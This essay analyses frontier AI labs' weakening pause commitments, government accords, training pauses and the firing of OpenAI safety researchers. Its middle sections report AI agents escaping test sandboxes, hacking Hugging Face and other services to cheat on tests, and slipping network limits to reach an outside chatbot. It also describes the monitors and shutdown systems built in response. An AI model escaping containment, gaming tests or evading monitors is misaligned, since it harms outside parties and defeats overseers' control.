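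The tests worked less well. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But a model that passes may still be of little use to a real attacker. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence is still ambiguous. This is partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway, but found that it couldn't use a doubtful result to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived.

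METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed this type of policy in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of these policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Supporters saw the policies as a practical kind of pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger argued that people campaigning for a pause had no coherent policy, and that good company policies were a necessary first step.

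### What Anthropic withdrew

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised that the company would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

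Anthropic had relaxed parts of the policy before. According to its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), it once finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it activated Level 3, it dropped the requirement that this level stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that they hardly affected the risk. Both explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic made each change at about the time the requirement became inconvenient.

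The timing of version 3 raises a similar suspicion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, says he began pushing for it in February 2025, so it wasn't a sudden reaction to one model.

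Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, which it lists in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival at that level can argue strongly that its own models are safe | To delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
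| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The situation in the last row is missing from the list in Anthropic's appendix. Mowshowitz pointed out the omission in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and said that this situation is the most likely one. Anthropic has since added a sentence to the appendix. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the list doesn't cover. It could decide against a pause and still keep that promise.

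The promises to delay also depend on what counts as highly capable, and Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Since July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a major reason.

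Doubling the pace is a high bar. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold. If AI made research dramatically faster but, for example, a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, the overall pace would not change and the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

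### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes more information about its risks. Every three to six months it releases a Risk Report, which estimates how dangerous its models are, describes its safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must say so if it considers a model dangerous, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades itself in public. By April it had met two of them, one of which required it only to launch some ambitious security research projects, not to complete them.

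Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their criticism. In April, Anthropic gave more power over this process to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board. The Trust can now ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

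A critical review does not stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, although the board and the Trust must also approve the report if the company's case depends heavily on its rivals being just as dangerous. Karnofsky thinks it helps that the reports can't block a release, because their writers have less reason to play down bad news. He may be right that this makes the reports more honest, but a company can still release a model after reporting a serious danger.

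Anthropic has also reduced how many employees see the complete reports. Under version 3.0, all employees with regular clearance received them. Since July, Anthropic has had to share them with at least 200 people, which would be less than 4% of the 5,567 employees LinkedIn showed that month. Everyone else with clearance gets a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic wants to protect very sensitive information as it grows, but the change also prevents employees from objecting to passages they can't see.

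### Does it help to pause alone?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every lab does. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also thought one company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. The think tank RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

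If three labs are each about to release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 5.9%. If one lab pauses and the risk from the other two models stays the same, the total falls to about 4%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other models above about 3%. That could happen if the rivals relied on the careful lab's safety research, or if they rushed to win its customers. But it isn't obvious that the effect would be so large, and Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of it.

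The objection to version 3 is that it keeps the promise to pause only for the cases where a delay would set Anthropic back least. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it can wait without falling behind, and it may stop waiting once the lead is gone. If every rival is careful, they are held back about as much as Anthropic is. But Anthropic promises nothing specific for the case where a reckless competitor is close behind and a pause could lose Anthropic its position. A promise is most useful when the company would otherwise be tempted to do the opposite, so outsiders most needed a commitment in the cases Anthropic left out.

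Anthropic could answer that it would be foolish to promise to sacrifice its position for no benefit, and that nobody should want it to keep such a promise. GovAI, an AI governance research group, takes roughly this view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

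People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong version of his post recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic staff had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited the commenter to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz objected that people had made important decisions based on such promises.

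Anthropic's argument depends on the danger being real, so the revision is weak evidence that concern inside the company fell. A lab that feared catastrophe and believed its rivals were worse might make the same change. Jacob Coxon later described Anthropic's staff as holding roughly these views. The revision is better evidence that concern there does not reliably lead to restraint.

Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it instead proposes that governments should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous releases, with fines that are tied to a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover only large developers, including Anthropic. This fits Anthropic's argument about collective action, and a law would be much harder to revise than a company policy. But the proposal places little burden on Anthropic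 until a government agrees to it.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made its promises depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only after another developer has released such a system.

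METR's comparison records what several labs were promising at the end of 2025. OpenAI would not release a model at its "High" danger level without sufficient safeguards, and at "Critical" it required safeguards even during development. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. METR also listed Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both development and release.

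By the summer of 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel accused them of "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers are well-known advocates of stricter AI safety, so they may have judged the changes harshly. "Weakened or eliminated" also covers everything from adding an exception to dropping the promise entirely.

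Counting the frameworks that mention a halt would miss most of this change. Anthropic now promises much less, but it still has conditions for halting development, so METR could still include it in its count.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

While the labs were loosening their own promises, they signed new ones with governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

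The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by the board. They set no dates at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported, and met the companies on 3 December to agree on deadlines:

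| Due | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap for technical controls, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| January 2027 | Set minimum standards for internal controls |
| January 2027 | Meet a date for board reviews |

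The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports the roadmap in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), and Stan gives the date for board reviews. The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). However, the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, so a company that ignored the dates might still displease powerful people.

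Parts of the accord are new only to some of the signers. Anthropic and OpenAI already had teams that monitor their models, and both had committed to outside evaluators before the accord. A company that had neither by September would have to change more. None of the deadlines requires anyone to delay a model.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies, and France and Canada among the countries. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Sharing alerts could help labs avoid repeating an incident like the break-in at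 Hugging Face.

### Grading a promise

Four questions help compare these different promises. Could an outsider tell when the promise applies? Does the required action reduce the danger and make the company give something up? Does someone who doesn't profit from going ahead make the decision? Does the company lose anything besides its reputation if it breaks the promise?

| | Anthropic's policy before version 3 | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | White House accord |
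|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partial: named capabilities, ambiguous tests | Weak: a disputed threshold plus a judgment about rivals | Strong: mostly fixed dates |
| Required action | Strong: no training or release without safeguards | Partial: delay in two situations, regular reports in all | Weak: teams, auditors and standards, but no delay |
| Who decides | Weak: Anthropic | Weak to partial: Anthropic, with outside comment and sometimes the Trust's approval | Weak: mainly the companies, though the task force helps set dates |
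| Penalty | Weak: embarrassment | Weak: embarrassment | Weak: embarrassment, perhaps official displeasure |

The accord has the clearest trigger because dates are easy to check, but it requires the least. Anthropic's old policy required the most, though its tests were ambiguous and its later safety levels largely undefined. The new policy provides for better outside scrutiny but makes a weaker commitment to act. The Paris Call would be weak on all four questions, because "where appropriate" leaves both the trigger and the decision to the signatories.

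A California law, SB 53, may add a legal penalty for breaking safety promises. METR quotes the law as requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. However, a company can rewrite its framework, and Anthropic addresses the law through a separate compliance document as well as its other publications, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy might have no legal consequence. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic describes its roadmap as goals rather than commitments partly to avoid violating such laws.

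### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", a day before the company's shares began trading. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

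The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. A safety researcher might sign because they think Anthropic takes too many risks, and an accelerationist because they find its warnings hypocritical. The number of signers is therefore a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. It also doesn't measure opinion inside Anthropic, whose employees could agree with every criticism and still think the company is safer than its rivals.

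Anthropic answers the charge of racing with its February argument against pausing alone, and Amodei was still rejecting a pause in November. The statement allows at least a rough estimate of how much breaking the old promise hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February and critics attacked the company for it all year, but in November investors still bought its shares in the largest public offering on record.

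## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models in 2026, and Anthropic did so once, even though both had loosened their written promises to pause. A pause is much stronger evidence of concern than a signature on a petition, because the lab has to delay its own work. But all three pauses followed unauthorized actions by AI agents, so labs may still stop only after an accident.

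### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how good several of its models were at hacking. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. Its agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in, 93% were among those 198.

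OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating through an unapproved channel and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team closed some of the gaps they had used. But the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Within days the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

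The company also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI first halted research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked the jobs one by one before letting them resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in this training for the latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned run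 was still on hold.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model even during development. The company therefore slowed work on Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

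| Period | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Jobs that OpenAI had checked and moved to safer environments |
| Two weeks after the break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Work outside that training |
| Until 28 August | The largest reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
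| From 7 August | Astra jobs that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra jobs that did |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by the latest models inside the company | ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on |

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The run was presumably for the powerful new model that OpenAI told reporters about on the day Coxon resigned, since OpenAI gave the same starting date for both. By 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

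OpenAI had some evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave both models the hardest tasks from the test that led to the break-in, with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But the researchers designed the test around an incident they already understood, so a model could pass it and still misbehave in a situation nobody had anticipated.

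OpenAI also judged its own compliance with the framework. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. That was also the month when the company first had to apply the framework to a possibly Critical model.

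### The second pause

On 20 September, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside the company. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that a monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes and people began reviewing it three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the run. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the July break-in.

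OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and announced that it had paused work on its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had also just disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

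北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided not to restart the run in which the escape happened. OpenAI planned to begin a new run with more alignment training, even though the old one already penalized such escapes. A lab that discards a run instead of suspending it also loses the computing time already used.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start on the day of the escape. Condon dates the decision to halt to 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. OpenAI announced the resumption about three weeks later, on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

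### The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that a lab should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

In a safety case for a training run, a company might claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. Three other claims could support this: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would quickly notice if it did, and staff could stop it before it did any damage. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to escape. The incident of 20 September would have refuted the first claim, supported the second, and raised doubts about the third.

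A safety case requires the people who want to continue a training run to show that it is safe enough. Without one, a worried researcher may have to show that the run is dangerous before anyone stops it. However, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make rigorous, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. The documents it writes today are therefore probably much less reliable than a safety case for an aircraft.

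OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. A central system can also stop the output of any research job within 35 seconds of an order. This system is probably Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

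The automatic stop is more important than the 35-second halt because it removes the wait for people to give the order. That wait was over two hours on 20 September, so the 35-second halt alone would have made little difference. If the first alert had triggered an automatic stop, the run would have ended about a quarter of an hour after the escape. However, false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, and staff may be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

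The ban on live internet access may cost OpenAI more than either pause did, because a lab that trains models to search the web without letting them use it has to maintain a substitute for as long as the ban lasts. Since that expense is ongoing, it would be a good sign of OpenAI's priorities if the company kept the ban when a competitor dropped its own.

### Anthropic's response to its own incidents

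On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

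Depending on when its pause began, Anthropic may have been pausing when it said that no pause was required. The statement could still have been sincere, because a company can take a precaution it doesn't consider strictly necessary. But anyone who compared the two labs in mid-August would have concluded, probably wrongly, that only OpenAI was pausing.

In Anthropic's incidents, the models had internet access because of a mistake in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI's models found their own way out. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which a model had acted on real systems outside the test. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning" by continuing to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

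The company built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nolan adds that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That was about three months before the incidents came to light, so it is some evidence that Anthropic gives up product work for security without first discovering an accident of its own.

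### How much a pause costs

METR reported on 20 November that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

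A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so two weeks is about an eighth of a doubling. If progress is steady, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/110) in *t* days:

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (the second pause) | 0.10 | 7% |
| 14 days (the reinforcement learning pause) | 0.13 | 9% |
| 38 days (the largest run, if OpenAI held it from 21 July to 28 August) | 0.35 | 27% |
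| One year | 3.3 | About 900% |

If a lab on track to have a model that could do 27-hour tasks by a certain date stopped all progress for two weeks, its model on that date could do tasks of just under 25 hours, a difference few customers would notice. With a delay of a year, the lower end of what Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, its model on that date could only do tasks of less than three hours.

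These figures probably overstate the losses from the short pauses, because much research continued and the lab could prepare experiments to run later. But they leave out the losses from moving staff to security work, keeping many jobs on hold after the two weeks ended, and using extra compute on monitoring, which OpenAI still does. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. I guess the whole episode delayed its progress by weeks, perhaps by more than a month on the largest models, but not by several months.

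A lab also loses less ground by pausing if its competitors pause too. Anthropic paused at around the same time, possibly for longer, so OpenAI probably lost little ground to it. But OpenAI could not have counted on that pause from Anthropic's public statements, which makes OpenAI's decision somewhat better evidence of concern about safety.

A pause is also better judged by whether it allowed enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard than by its length. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving yourself that time, which could be two weeks or a year, Axios reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

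### Does concern stop work, or only an incident?

The July break-in is the best evidence that labs need an incident before they will stop work. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier, but the company kept training and testing until its agents had broken into another company. The failure was partly poor communication, because the leaders who restarted the tests in July did not know what their colleagues had seen. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the July petition, and added that next time the labs should act before they lose control of anything.

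The slowdown of Astra is evidence of the opposite, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model had hurt anyone. The written rule may have worked as intended. But the company was then dealing with the aftermath of the break-in, and we can't know whether it would have applied the rule as strictly otherwise.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. This case comes closest to showing an effect of concern alone. But OpenAI delayed a release rather than a training run, and did so during the second pause, the day before AI executives were due to meet President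 Trump.

The risk of losing staff can also push a lab to pause. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, argued in August that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, had recently left, as had others. If Freedman is right, the incident gave OpenAI a reason to pause, and its employees' concern made it harder not to.

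I think incidents still trigger the pauses in training, but smaller incidents are now enough. In July, OpenAI stopped training after a break-in at another company. In September, it stopped after a model had reached a chatbot, with no reported damage. Growing concern would explain that change, but so would political pressure, which had increased a great deal after Coxon's resignation.

The public record may also exaggerate the role of incidents in prompting pauses. A victim can report a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but outsiders learn of a pause only if the lab announces it, and both labs announced theirs late. There could have been other, unannounced pauses that followed only a researcher's warning. I doubt many of these were large, because a lab accused of racing would have good reason to publicize a large pause.

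To separate the two readings, we would need to see a lab stop a large training run because its safety case had failed a review, at a time when no agent had escaped and politicians were paying little attention. Failing that, OpenAI could publish a log of serious internal warnings and its response to each. If staff raised 40 warnings in a year and the company stopped work after 10 of them before anything had gone wrong, concern would clearly be having an effect. If it stopped only when two of the problems staff had warned about had already caused incidents, it would need to explain why it hadn't stopped after the other 38 warnings.

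## The dismissed OpenAI researchers and METR's outside reviews

On 1 October 2026, the day OpenAI resumed training after its second pause, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the third, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. If people in such jobs can't object safely, a lab may never hear from its best-informed critics. Outsiders then depend on evaluators such as METR to learn what is happening inside.

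### Dissolved teams and departures

OpenAI had already dissolved several teams whose names suggested safety work. It ended the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after promising the team 20% of the company's compute. In February 2026 it ended the Mission Alignment team, a small group that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. In August it dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That month, OpenAI was working out whether Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework.

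Counting these as three losses for safety would be misleading. The end of Mission Alignment probably had little effect on safety research, because the team mostly worked on communication. Superalignment was a much bigger loss, because OpenAI lost both of the team's leaders at the same time.

The Preparedness team is the hardest to judge. If OpenAI moved most of the team into the groups that train models, they might catch problems sooner because they would see each model earlier, but they would no longer have a manager whose whole job was to argue for their findings. If OpenAI instead gave the team's duties to people who were already busy, much of the work might stop. The announcement would be the same in both cases, so outsiders would need to know how many hours and how much compute went to the work before and after the change, and whether anyone doing it can still delay a release.

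Departures are ambiguous too. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months before August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, suspected that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) but not ready for it. He told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research on the risks had faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

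If Kokotajlo was right, the exodus is good evidence that the people who left were worried, but it also changed who remained. If 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are very worried and 15 of them resign, a survey of the remaining staff would show the very worried share falling from 30% to about 18%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Some of the worried people also left OpenAI for Anthropic, including Jan Leike and co-founder John Schulman in 2024. Such moves don't change the number of worried people at frontier labs, but they may explain part of the gap between the two companies' signing rates in the July petition.

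### What the three researchers say happened

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied on X the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not say which policies or what information were involved.

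Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that it gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Researchers can currently catch some misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but newer designs could make that reasoning harder to read. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

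Wang's case was different. An executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she reported this to the executive within minutes.

The three also deny being the source of a story in The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor, and say the story undermined their work. They had heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

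### What outsiders can't establish

OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers write that the company was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Both may be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information without having decided what its contact person may tell an investigator. Settling the matter would require comparing the rules in force that summer with the messages the researchers sent and the approvals they had received. The board's safety committee, which Paul Christiano had joined a month earlier, is better placed than any outsider to do that.

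Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. His own work and Korbak's make this plausible, because METR's report on the break-in was embarrassing and an agreement on monitorability could have restricted which models OpenAI builds. Wang's email problem posed no obvious threat to the company's interests, so it fits Balesni's account less well, unless it was a pretext. OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information. That explanation covers all three cases, but it is so general that OpenAI could also have used it to hide another reason.

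OpenAI had fired safety researchers before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one, for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed a plan, unrelated to catastrophic risk, to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

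These cases could be a pattern of retaliation. But safety researchers work with outside organisations more than most of their colleagues, so they would be dismissed for breaking confidentiality rules more often even if the company enforced those rules evenly. Journalists are also more likely to report the firing of a safety researcher than the firing of an accountant. It would help to know how many people OpenAI dismissed for mishandling information in each department, and how many it only warned for similar conduct.

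The dismissals may discourage others from voicing concern, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. The letter warns that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". That uncertainty would also make later measures of concern harder to interpret. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition. If only 200 signed a similar petition next year, the drop could mean that fewer employees were worried about AI, or that some who were worried didn't sign because they feared losing their jobs.

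Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system. The test may have taken place before the dismissals, so its publication is only weak evidence that OpenAI still welcomes this kind of scrutiny.

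### A survey of 16 people

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own risks since at least October 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, then asked for more evidence.

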